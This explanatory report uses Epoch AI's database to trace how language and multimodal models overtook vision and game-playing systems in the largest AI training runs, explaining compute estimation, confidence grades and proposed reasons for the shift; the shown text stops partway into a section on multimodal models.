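# How language and multimodal models came to dominate the largest AI training runs

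## What does Epoch AI count, and how does it estimate the size of a training run?

Before about 2019, many of the largest AI training runs produced image-recognition and game-playing systems. Since then, most have produced language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2023, more and more of them have produced models that take in images or sound as well as text.

The figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models and estimates, where it can, how much computation went into training each one. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) counted 81 models above a fixed size. Of these, 69 were language models and 5 combined language with vision. The other 7 had learned from no text. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5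 come next in its table of notable models, and Epoch AI labels all three as both language and multimodal models.

### FLOP, training compute and domain

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which gradually adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds). Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with a count of operations because people often write both as "FLOPS".

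*Estimation*, part of the documentation for Epoch AI's database, describes some of its conventions for counting operations. Epoch AI counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP, although many chips perform it as a single instruction. It counts low-precision and high-precision operations equally, although chips perform low-precision ones faster. For some older models, which used whole-number arithmetic, the database gives the number of whole-number operations instead of FLOP.

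Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, including the training of any earlier model it builds on. The table lists DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Most of that, 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, went into training DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on. Likewise, the total for a multimodal model built on a language model includes the language model's training compute.

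The total leaves out failed attempts and trial experiments because researchers generally publish nothing about computation that didn't feed into the final model, according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022). By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The finding therefore applies only to runs that produced a finished model, and these data can't show how developers split their whole computing budget between kinds of AI.

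A domain is Epoch's label for the broad field in which a model works, and Epoch AI's *Records* allows several labels per model. GPT-4 carries three (multimodal, language and vision). Galactica, a language model from Meta that also handles biology tasks, counts under both language and biology. Four kinds of model matter most here:

- A vision model learns to recognise what an image shows, often from pictures that people have labelled.
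- A game-playing model learns which moves lead to a win, often by playing against itself.
- A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, a token being a word or a piece of one.
- A multimodal model, at least near the top of the compute ranking, is a language model that has also learned to handle images, and sometimes sound or video.

These kinds of training use their FLOP for different things. Epoch AI notes that most of the training compute for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that play the board game Go, went into simulating games to produce data. Language models, by contrast, train mostly on text that already exists.

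### The database and its three selections

The database grew out of *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which compiled training-compute figures for 123 "milestone" systems. An earlier OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez had used 15. In the larger sample, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and roughly every 6 months afterwards. Sevilla and colleagues also saw a separate group of much larger runs appear in late 2015, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo, though they said they picked the members of that group partly by intuition.

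By November 2026 Epoch AI's database listed over 3,700 models, the oldest from 1950. It included training-compute figures for 1,429 of them, or 38%. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, and probably worse for specialised fields such as audio generation.

Few analyses use the whole collection. They usually draw on one of three selections, and a single model can belong to all of them.

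| Selection | Rule | Models, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notable | Improved the state of the art, drew many citations, mattered historically, cost a lot to train or found wide use | 1,128 |
| Frontier | Among the top five by training compute at release | 138 |
| Large-scale | More than 10^23 FLOP | 521, including possible cases |

Epoch AI's notability rule is its loosest. Its data page lists a threshold of over 1,000 citations, while its documentation lists over 5,000, and staff can add a model at their discretion. Wide use means more than a million monthly users. To meet the cost test, a model must have cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater.

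The other two rules both concern size, but they behave differently over time. The 10^23 FLOP threshold is fixed. In May 2020 it was close to the most compute anyone had used, since GPT-3, then the largest language model, took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training compute at the frontier has since grown four- to fivefold a year, so the threshold is now closer to the middle of the range. Rahman and colleagues counted 21 models above it from 2022 and 42 from 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the running total at 324 or more, only 156 of them notable. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI rules also treats 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is "general-purpose", provided that it can generate language, or images or video from text.

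The count gives every large-scale model the same weight, regardless of how much computation its training took. In November 2023, Nvidia released Nemotron-3-8B, a small language model that took 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, which took about 2.2 × 10^25. GPT-4 Turbo's training run was some 120 times larger, but each model adds one to the count. A statement like "85% of large-scale models are language models" therefore reflects how commonly developers train language models of at least moderate size. It does not measure language models' share of the computation, and it could be true even if the largest run of the year produced another kind of model.

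A top-five or top-ten rule comes closer to showing where the largest runs go, because the compute needed to qualify rises as training runs grow. A new run of GPT-3's size would now be about 1,600 times smaller than Grok 4 and nowhere near the list. But the list is short and depends on the cut-off. Epoch AI used the top ten in its 2024 analysis and still did on its data page in July 2026, but by November it had switched to the top five, so counts of frontier models from before and after that change aren't comparable. In the 2024 analysis, Epoch AI tried every cut-off from 1 to 20 and got fairly stable growth rates, but it didn't test how the cut-off affects the mix of domains.

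### Three ways of estimating compute

Sometimes a developer publishes the size of a training run, and Epoch records that figure. Otherwise, Epoch estimates it, and prefers to do this by counting operations when it knows enough about the model.

**Counting operations.** Running one token through a model (a "forward pass") takes about two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. To learn from that token, the computer then works backwards through the model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why this costs about twice as much: at each layer the computer must find out how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's input, and each calculation is about as much work as the forward pass. Two FLOP forwards and four backwards make six, hence the rule of thumb:

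training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the model goes through its data more than once, every repeat counts. For GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, so

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23 for the same model. It also lists the same parameter and token counts, so its figure is a check on the arithmetic more than on the inputs.

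The rule has exceptions, some of which matter when comparing domains. Image-recognition networks often apply the same parameters repeatedly across a picture, so the parameter count understates the computation, and one has to count connections instead. For "mixture-of-experts" models, the total parameter count overstates the computation because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Only those active parameters belong in the formula. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token, so using the total would inflate the estimate more than tenfold.

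The shortcut can be inaccurate even for an ordinary language model if the model is small. Epoch counts the operations layer by layer for the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design nearly all later language models share, and gets about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut, using 210 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives about 9.5 × 10^18 FLOP. Most of the gap comes from the model's embedding tables, which turn words into lists of numbers. They hold over a quarter of its parameters, but the computer only looks up values in them, which requires no arithmetic.

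**Working from the hardware.** Where the design of a model is secret or awkward to count, the chips may give it away:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's advertised speed that a real training run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, and for large runs it is typically between 30% and 50%. Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020 that generated pictures. OpenAI reported that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips for one day or the equivalent. A V100 can perform 125 × 10^12 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With utilisation at 30%,

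2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

OpenAI stated neither the precision nor the utilisation, so both inputs are guesses. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI's assumptions have also changed over the years, and for the 2022 dataset it often assumed a utilisation of only 10%. By the same formula, a single V100 at 30% utilisation would need about 85 years to reach the 10^23 FLOP threshold.

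When a model is well documented, Epoch AI can check one method against the other. Meta published both the chip-hours and the token count for Llama 2-70B, a language model from 2023. Epoch AI's estimate is 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP using the hardware method and 8.4 × 10^23 using the operation count, a difference of about 9%.

When developers disclose too little for either calculation, as many developers of leading models now do, Epoch can estimate training compute from test scores. It takes models with known compute, plots their scores on a benchmark (a standard test) against that compute, and fits an S-shaped curve. It then uses the curve to find the amount of compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. Epoch repeats this over many benchmarks and takes the median. It used this method to estimate that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

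A better-designed model scores higher on the same compute, so the method could overestimate the size of its training run. To limit this, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It then tested the method on models whose compute it knew, withholding those figures, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Some were further off, such as the estimate of 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, whose true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

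Epoch doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate training compute for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models do much of their computing while answering, so their scores may relate differently to training compute. The method also doesn't work for image and video generators, which have no common benchmarks. For these, Epoch instead considers which products users prefer and how many chips the developer has. This evidence may suggest that a training run passed some compute threshold, but it is rarely enough for a numerical estimate.

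### Confidence grades

Each entry has a grade for how far off it might be. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the grades have stood for 90% confidence intervals, ranges that should contain the true value nine times in ten:

- **Confident:** within a factor of 3 either way
- **Likely:** within a factor of 10
- **Speculative:** within a factor of about 31

Epoch AI's confidence grade covers a model's parameters, dataset size and training compute, and reflects whichever is least certain, so the compute estimate is sometimes more reliable than a poor grade suggests. A language model can still be graded Confident when Epoch has to guess the utilisation of its training chips.

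Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. OpenAI never published the details, so the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run. Taken literally, an uncertainty of a factor of 31 means the true value could be anywhere from about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a little over twice the figure for GPT-3, to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the estimate for Grok 4.

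An error of that size could easily reverse the order of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which is listed at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. That wouldn't affect the comparison between domains, because both are multimodal language models. The order matters more when neighbours in the ranking come from different domains. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, and Meena, a Google chatbot, appeared three months apart around the start of 2020, and both are listed at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if both estimates were graded Confident, either run could be the larger one.

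## When did language models overtake vision and game-playing systems?

Language models overtook vision and game-playing systems between 2018 and 2020, depending on the measure. From 2018 onwards, they made up most of each year's ten largest notable training runs, but most of those runs were still small. In May 2020 a language model, GPT-3, took the record for the largest single run, and no other kind of model has retaken it in the data up to September 2025.

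### The ten largest runs of each year

Epoch AI's list of notable models with known training compute covers 2010 to September 2025. The table below is this report's own count, by domain, of the ten largest models on that list from each year. "Language" includes multimodal models, and the last column gives language's share of the ten runs' combined compute.

| Year | Language | Vision | Games | Other | Language's share of compute |
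|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 59% |
| 2017 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 5% |
| 2018 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 2019 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 33% |
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 (2 speech, 1 biology) | 96% |
| 2021 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2022 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 (image generation) | 97% |
| 2023 | 10 (4 multimodal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2024 | 10 (5 multimodal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2025, to September | 10 (5 multimodal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

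Vision models took seven of the top ten places in 2016, but the list has only 15 models from that year, and the tenth-place model used about 50,000 times less compute than the first. GNMT, Google's translation system, came first and accounts for nearly all of language's 59%. In 2017, six of the top ten were game-playing systems: three versions of DeepMind's Go program and its successors, two poker programs, and an OpenAI system for the video game Dota 2.

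Six of the largest training runs of 2018 trained language models, including OpenAI's GPT-1 and Google's BERT. But together, the six used only about an eighth as much compute as the year's largest run, which trained Facebook's image-recognition model ResNeXt-101.

A year-by-year count also leaves out large runs from earlier years. A ranking of all models released to date is closer to how Epoch AI defines a frontier model. In that ranking, the top ten at the end of 2018 included only two language models, along with four vision models and four game-playing systems. By the end of 2019, six of the top ten were language models, so "since about 2019" is a fair date for when they became the majority of the largest runs.

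In 2019, language models didn't yet account for most of the compute in the largest training runs. Game-playing systems used 59% of the compute in that year's top ten, and the two largest runs were AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2. The list includes some projects more than once, with two sizes of Google's T5, three models from Nvidia's Megatron project and two versions of OpenAI Five. A top ten with one entry per project would have seven language models, two game-playing systems and one vision model.

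In 2020, the six largest training runs were all for language models. The rest of the top ten were for two speech recognisers, a protein model and an image recogniser, each using less than 10^22 FLOP. In 2021, all of the top ten were for language models. Google's ViT-G/14, the largest vision model that year, ranked twelfth, and the largest language model used about 34 times as much compute.

The 2022 row counts some training runs more than once. Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM all build on Google's PaLM and their totals include its compute, so PaLM's training run in effect fills four of the ten places. Meta's OPT-175B fills two, since the chatbot BlenderBot 3 builds on it. If each base model counts once, the top ten has eight language models and two image generators, Google's Parti and OpenAI's DALL·E 2, and language's share of the compute falls to about 90%. The raw count therefore somewhat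 understates how close image generation was to the top in 2022, though Parti used only about a fifth as much compute as PaLM.

Multimodal models quickly came to account for the largest training runs. DeepMind's Flamingo, which answers questions about images and video, used 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute in 2022, about one-eleventh as much as PaLM. The three largest runs of 2023 were all multimodal, as were the five largest of 2025. The lower half of the 2025 list of largest runs consists entirely of text-only models, including some from Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu AI.

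### The largest run to date

The next table shows the record from 2016 onward, using the same list. If one project set several records on the same day, the table shows only the largest.

| Released | Model | Domain | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Games | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| September 2016 | GNMT | Language | 6.6 × 10^21 |
| May 2018 | ResNeXt-101 | Vision | 8.7 × 10^21 |
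| September 2019 | Megatron-BERT | Language | 2.2 × 10^22 |
| October 2019 | T5-11B | Language | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| October 2019 | AlphaStar | Games | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Language | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | Language | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| September 2021 | FLAN 137B | Language | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Language | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| June 2022 | Minerva | Language | 2.7 × 10^24 |
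| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Multimodal | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | Multimodal | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Multimodal | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | Multimodal | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | Multimodal | 5.0 × 10^26 |

Until 2020, the record for the largest training run kept moving between domains, and language systems held it before GPT-3. The language model SNM-skip held it from December 2014 until AlphaGo, and GNMT later held it for 19 months. T5-11B held it for one week before the game-playing system AlphaStar, whose training run was more than three times as large, took the record.

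The May 2020 date for language models taking the lead is uncertain. Meena had already matched AlphaStar's training compute that January. GPT-3's estimated compute is about 2.8 times AlphaStar's, but even estimates with Epoch AI's best confidence grade could be wrong by enough to close that gap. FLAN 137B, released in September 2021, is listed at 18 times AlphaStar's compute, so only a much larger error would put the change later than that.

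### The AlphaGo revision

Until recently, Epoch AI's estimates supported a different history. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues named AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, as the first models to pass 10^23 FLOP, with more than ten times the compute of any earlier model. Epoch AI's current list puts AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20, so the estimates have fallen by factors of at least 290 and 150, respectively.

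The change probably happened between June 2025 and March 2026. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2025) uses Epoch AI's count of models above 10^23 FLOP. The series began in 2017 in the data retrieved on 10 June 2025, but in 2019 in the data retrieved on 7 March 2026. AlphaStar is the only 2019 model above that threshold in Epoch AI's current list. Its compute estimate may also have changed, because Rahman and colleagues found no game-playing model above 10^23 FLOP after AlphaGo Zero.

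Epoch AI doesn't mention the AlphaGo revision in its changelog, and its guide to the estimates has no rule for self-play, the games a program plays against itself. A plausible explanation is that the new figures leave out the computation used to play those games, but this is only an inference.

Rough arithmetic makes this believable. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, ran its network about 800 times to choose each move in self-play. Each run takes two FLOP per parameter, so producing one position takes about 1,600 FLOP per parameter. Training on that position once takes about six. Leaving out self-play would therefore cut the total by a factor of roughly 270, about the size of the revision. A mistake in the inputs is a less likely explanation, since even Epoch AI's loosest confidence grade allows for an error of only about a factor of 31.

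If the inference is right, the old figures measured all the computation used to produce the trained player, while the new ones measure only the learning. Epoch AI may also have applied the change unevenly, since AlphaGo Lee, an earlier version of the program, is now listed at 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, above AlphaGo Zero. The games column may therefore mix the two measures.

The revision hardly changes the lists of each year's ten largest runs, because AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are on the 2017 list with either set of figures, but it greatly changes which systems set records. With the old figures, game-playing systems took the record in 2017, and ResNeXt-101, Megatron-BERT, T5-11B and AlphaStar never held it. GPT-3 barely broke it, if at all. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 calculation by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but in their own 2022 dataset,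 AlphaGo Zero remained the largest run until August 2021.

With self-play counted, games led by a wide margin for about three years, or nearly four, before language caught up. On the current figures, the two fields reached 10^23 FLOP within three months of each other. Language models led from 2021 at the latest in both versions.

Estimates of how fast frontier compute has grown depend on whether they include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. In a May 2024 analysis, Epoch AI excluded both as outliers and estimated that frontier compute had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Including them lowered the estimate to 3.3-fold a year.

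### Did language models grow faster?

A ranking shows who was in front, but not how they got there. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate growth trend to each domain, using systems from 2009 to early 2022:

| Domain | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 36 | 4.8 months | 4.1 to 6.2 |
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 months | 5.1 to 7.4 |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 months | −4.1 to 35.5 |

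A doubling time of 4.8 months means that language grew about 5.7-fold a year, compared with fourfold for vision. But the two intervals overlap, and Sevilla and colleagues describe language and vision as following the same pattern as the whole dataset. The paper is therefore only weak evidence that language grew faster over the full period. It gives better evidence that language training runs were larger by the end, when the fitted line had reached about 2 × 10^23 FLOP for language and only about 6 × 10^21 for vision.

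Game-playing systems show no usable trend. The interval for their doubling time includes negative values, which would mean training runs were shrinking. Sevilla and colleagues suggest this may be because they had too few systems, because different games may be different domains, or because nobody had scaled up game-playing as systematically as other fields.

Epoch AI's May 2024 analysis covers language models over a shorter period, starting with the Transformer in June 2017. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from then to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 7.4 to 12.2, compared with 4.1-fold a year for notable models of all kinds between 2010 and May 2024.

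Part of that gap may come from the starting date. Epoch AI started the fit in June 2017, when the Transformer came out, because it had little data on earlier language models. The fit therefore leaves out GNMT, which came out nine months earlier and whose compute no later language model in the current list exceeded until Facebook's RoBERTa in July 2019. Starting at this low point for language makes the trend look steeper.

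Epoch AI then looked only at the language models that ranked among the ten largest at release. Their growth slowed around June 2020, to about fivefold a year (90% interval 3.1 to 7.3). To test the slowdown, Epoch AI refitted the curves to 1,000 random resamples of the data, and a trend with a bend fitted better than a steady one in 98% of them. A fit that also allows a sudden jump puts the break in June 2020 too, but gives growth of 6.7-fold a year afterwards. The two fits therefore differ less in the date than in the rate, although the date's 90% interval runs from April 2019 to December 2021.

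Epoch AI attributes the slowdown to language models catching up with the rest of the field. While the largest language models used much less training compute than the largest AI models of any kind, developers could scale them up faster than the frontier was growing. That was no longer possible once language models were the frontier. Fivefold growth is close to Epoch AI's estimates for frontier models in general, which fits this explanation.

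The fit uses only language models, so it provides no direct evidence about vision or games, and the AlphaGo revision doesn't affect it. A slowdown in mid-2020 could have had other causes, but the fit supports the dates from the rankings.

### Large-scale models in 2024

By 2024, there were enough models above 10^23 FLOP to compare domains beyond the top ten. In April, Rahman and colleagues counted 81 such models, 69 of which were language models. In October, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 221, including 198 language models.

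Language's share hardly changed between April and October, going from 91% to 90% if both counts include vision-language models. The apparent rise from 85% to 90% comes from a difference in counting. The April figure of 69 leaves out 5 vision-language models, while the October figure of 198 includes 30. The vision-language share grew from 6% to 14%.

Even that comparison is inexact, because only the October total includes unconfirmed models. The October page describes all 221 models as having known compute, but its own figures are 127 models known to exceed the threshold and 94 more that probably do. In April, Rahman and colleagues counted 81 confirmed models and kept another 86 possible cases separate. The possible cases included more image generators, video generators and robotics systems. Some of the growth in vision-language models could therefore come from adding the unconfirmed group,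 which includes models whose developers disclosed too little for an estimate. Anthropic's Claude 3 family, which accepts images as well as text, was unconfirmed in 2024.

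## Why did language attract more compute than vision or games?

Epoch AI's database gives each model's domain and training compute, but not the developer's reasons for training it. Four explanations are common: text is cheap and plentiful training data, larger language models improve predictably, one language model has many uses, and vision and game-playing models had less to gain from scale. All four could be partly right. But images share some of the advantages credited to language, and shared advantages can't explain why language attracted more compute.

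### Text as training data

A language model learns to predict the next token, which the text already contains, so nobody has to label the text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the abundance of text as one reason language was a natural domain for AI research at OpenAI. In vision, by contrast, the most successful pretraining methods still relied on labels, as Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) noted in *Scaling Vision Transformers*.

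Labeled images also provide less feedback than text for the same amount of computation. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes ViT-22B, a Google image-recognition model that splits each picture into 256 patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. In training, ViT-22B gets feedback on one set of labels for the whole picture, while a language model gets feedback on every token.

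But by 2021, hand labelling no longer limited the largest vision models. Zhai and colleagues used nearly 3 billion images, sorted by a semi-automatic system into about 30,000 categories. The labels were noisy, yet the largest models still improved when the dataset grew from 1 billion images to 3 billion. Image models can also be trained without labels. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained models to predict the next piece of an image, using about 100 million pictures from the web. A shortage of labelled data may therefore explain why language took an early lead, but not why that lead kept growing.

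Language also had an early advantage in hardware. Before the transformer, most language models were recurrent. They read a text one word at a time, and each step needed the result of the step before, so extra chips could do little to speed them up. A transformer can process every position in a training passage at once because the whole passage is known in advance. A mask stops each position from using the words that come after it.

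Chips can share the work of training in two ways. Each chip can hold a copy of the model and process different passages, and the chips then combine their updates. If the model is too big for one chip, each can hold a slice of the model's matrices and do part of every multiplication.

Kaplan and colleagues calculated how best to use more compute to train a language model. By their formulas, a developer with a thousand times more compute should train a model about 155 times larger, with batches of text about 5 times larger, but for only about 1.2 times as many successive steps. Almost all the extra work can therefore run in parallel. In its 2022 work on the Chinchilla model, DeepMind recommended using much more of the extra compute to train on additional data, but developers can still process much of that data in parallel.

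Transformers also work for images. ViT-22B, a vision transformer, trained at 54.9% of its chips' peak speed, compared with 46.2% for Google's language model PaLM. But language had a head start. Google's first Vision Transformer came out in October 2020, more than three years after the original Transformer and five months after GPT-3.

### Predictable returns

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A lower loss means better predictions. They found that loss followed a power law:

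L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The formula assumes enough data and the best model size for the budget, and it held across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

For a run of GPT-3's size, about 3,650 petaflop/s-days, the formula gives a loss of 1.76. That corresponds to a typical probability of 17% for the correct token. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11%, to 1.57, and raises the typical probability to 21%.

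*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, points out that with such small exponents, large multiples of compute produce only modest reductions in loss. But a developer can estimate the reduction in advance by training a series of small models, fitting a line to their losses and extending it to see roughly what a run 100 times larger would achieve. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024), a paper on image generation, describes this as a guide to allocating resources. Four months after the Kaplan paper, OpenAI released GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in that paper.

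The timing suggests that the scaling law helped justify GPT-3, but the law does little to explain the earlier shift to language. Language models already accounted for most of the largest runs by the end of 2019, before OpenAI published the law. The law also predicts a model's loss, which isn't the same as its usefulness, and it doesn't predict which tasks a larger model will be able to do.

Predictability wasn't unique to language, either. In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues found that images, video, combined images and text, and maths problems all followed a similar law, with one added term:

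L(C) = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α

L∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. Only the rest, called the reducible loss, shrinks as compute grows.

| Data | Exponent α | Floor L∞ (nats per token) | Fall in reducible loss from 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.048 | None measurable | 10% |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 3.13 | 35% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 2.21 | 21% |
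| Video | 0.14 | 0.95 | 28% |
| Maths problems | 0.17 | 0.14 | 32% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the language figure describes the whole loss and the others describe only the part above the floor. Even so, they make it unlikely that only language offered a reliable return.

A better argument for language comes from the floors, the levels below which a model's prediction loss cannot fall. Henighan and colleagues found that models with a billion parameters were already nearly perfect at predicting 8 × 8 images, but they found no measurable floor for even the largest language models. Still, 8 × 8 images are tiny, and larger images would need far larger models. When the team retrained its image models to classify pictures, accuracy kept improving with model size beyond the point where the original loss had begun to level off.

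### One model, many uses

Unlike a Go program, which only plays Go, a language model can translate, write code and answer questions, so a developer can spread the cost of one training run over many products and customers. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar argument about research in 2020, writing that most reasoning tasks can be expressed and tested efficiently in language.

In May 2026, Epoch AI attributed the rapid growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity to their fast-growing revenue and funding. This fits a financial explanation, but that capacity is used for serving customers as well as for training. Such growth also can't explain why language models filled all ten top places in 2021, because OpenAI didn't launch ChatGPT until November 2022. Before then, developers must have been acting on expected revenue, research interest or both.

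A language model can take on almost any task that a user can describe in writing, which gives it a much wider range of uses than a vision model. Rahman and colleagues noted that image generators such as DALL·E and Midjourney also became commercial products, and that several might be close to the compute frontier, though their developers rarely published training details. But these models only make pictures. ViT-22B has several uses, including classifying pictures, outlining objects and estimating depth, but its range is still much narrower than a language model's.

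### Limits in vision and games

Zhai and colleagues tested how far vision models could scale, using transformers with between 5 million and 2 billion parameters. The error rate E fell with compute C along a power law for over two orders of magnitude, then levelled off. They fitted the whole curve with

E = a(C + d)^−b + c

where c is the error that remains however much compute the developer adds, and d reflects the fact that even a trivial model gets some answers right. Their largest model, ViT-G/14, set a record of 90.45% on ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition. On a version of the test with revised labels, it scored 90.81%, barely ahead of the 90.72% of a smaller predecessor. Zhai and colleagues concluded that ImageNet classification was probably close to saturation.

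That may have been a limit of the test more than of the models. ViT-22B has about 5.5 times as many parameters as ViT-e, the previous largest model of its kind. With a simple classifier on top of each, the ImageNet score rose only from 89.26% to 89.51%. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, it rose from 71.54% to 74.30%. Djolonga and colleagues described the returns as diminishing but the improvement as still notable. The power law for language also has diminishing returns, so they don't set vision apart.

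Google released ViT-22B, a vision model trained with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, in February 2023. GPT-4, released a month later, used about 110 times as much. Vision was delayed partly by an engineering problem. At around 8 billion parameters, the usual training recipe became unstable after a few thousand steps, which Djolonga and colleagues fixed by adding a normalisation step. Vision might have scaled sooner if more developers had worked on such problems, so its smaller models could be a result of lower investment as well as a reason for it.

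Training runs for purely visual models have grown since then. Epoch AI lists Meta's video generator Movie Gen Video, from October 2024, at 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times as much as ViT-22B. But three months earlier, Meta had used about 24 times as much compute as Movie Gen Video for its language model Llama 3.1-405B.

The problem with games was that scores needn't rise smoothly with compute, as Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) found in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. In the shooting game StarPilot, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points, but little more to reach 15 or 20. To get a smooth law, Hilton and colleagues had to redefine performance as the least compute that any model in the same family would need to reach a given score. This let them compare model sizes, but not predict scores that no model had yet reached.

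They also found that, apart from a toy digit-labelling task, the best model size for a given compute budget was smaller in games than in language or image modelling, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. They suggest this is because rewards in games often come long after the moves that earned them, so the agent needs more play to learn which moves mattered. When they artificially lengthened this delay in the digit task, the amount of practice needed grew roughly in proportion. A developer must also pay to run the game itself, whereas text for pretraining already exists.

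None of this means that games could absorb less compute. A model learning Dota 2 needed about 2,000 times as much training as one of the same size on the digit task. The games used in the record runs were also among the more predictable ones. In a two-sided contest, a rating based on wins and losses provides a smoother measure of performance than points do. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found that AlphaZero's playing strength followed a power law in compute for the board games Connect Four and Pentago. Hilton and colleagues found a similar pattern for Dota 2, except at the highest skill levels.

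Both papers also came out after developers had stopped building record-sized game-playing systems, so neither can have caused the change. Research on the subject continues on a much smaller scale. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) used a rating of this kind to predict an agent's performance at up to 100 times more compute. Its largest agent set a record on the survival game Craftax with 10^19 FLOP, about 11,000 times less compute than AlphaStar used.

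### Why add images to a language model?

Developers usually build a multimodal model from a finished language model, according to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026). They attach a separately trained vision encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a small layer that converts these into a form the language model can use. They then continue training on images and text together.

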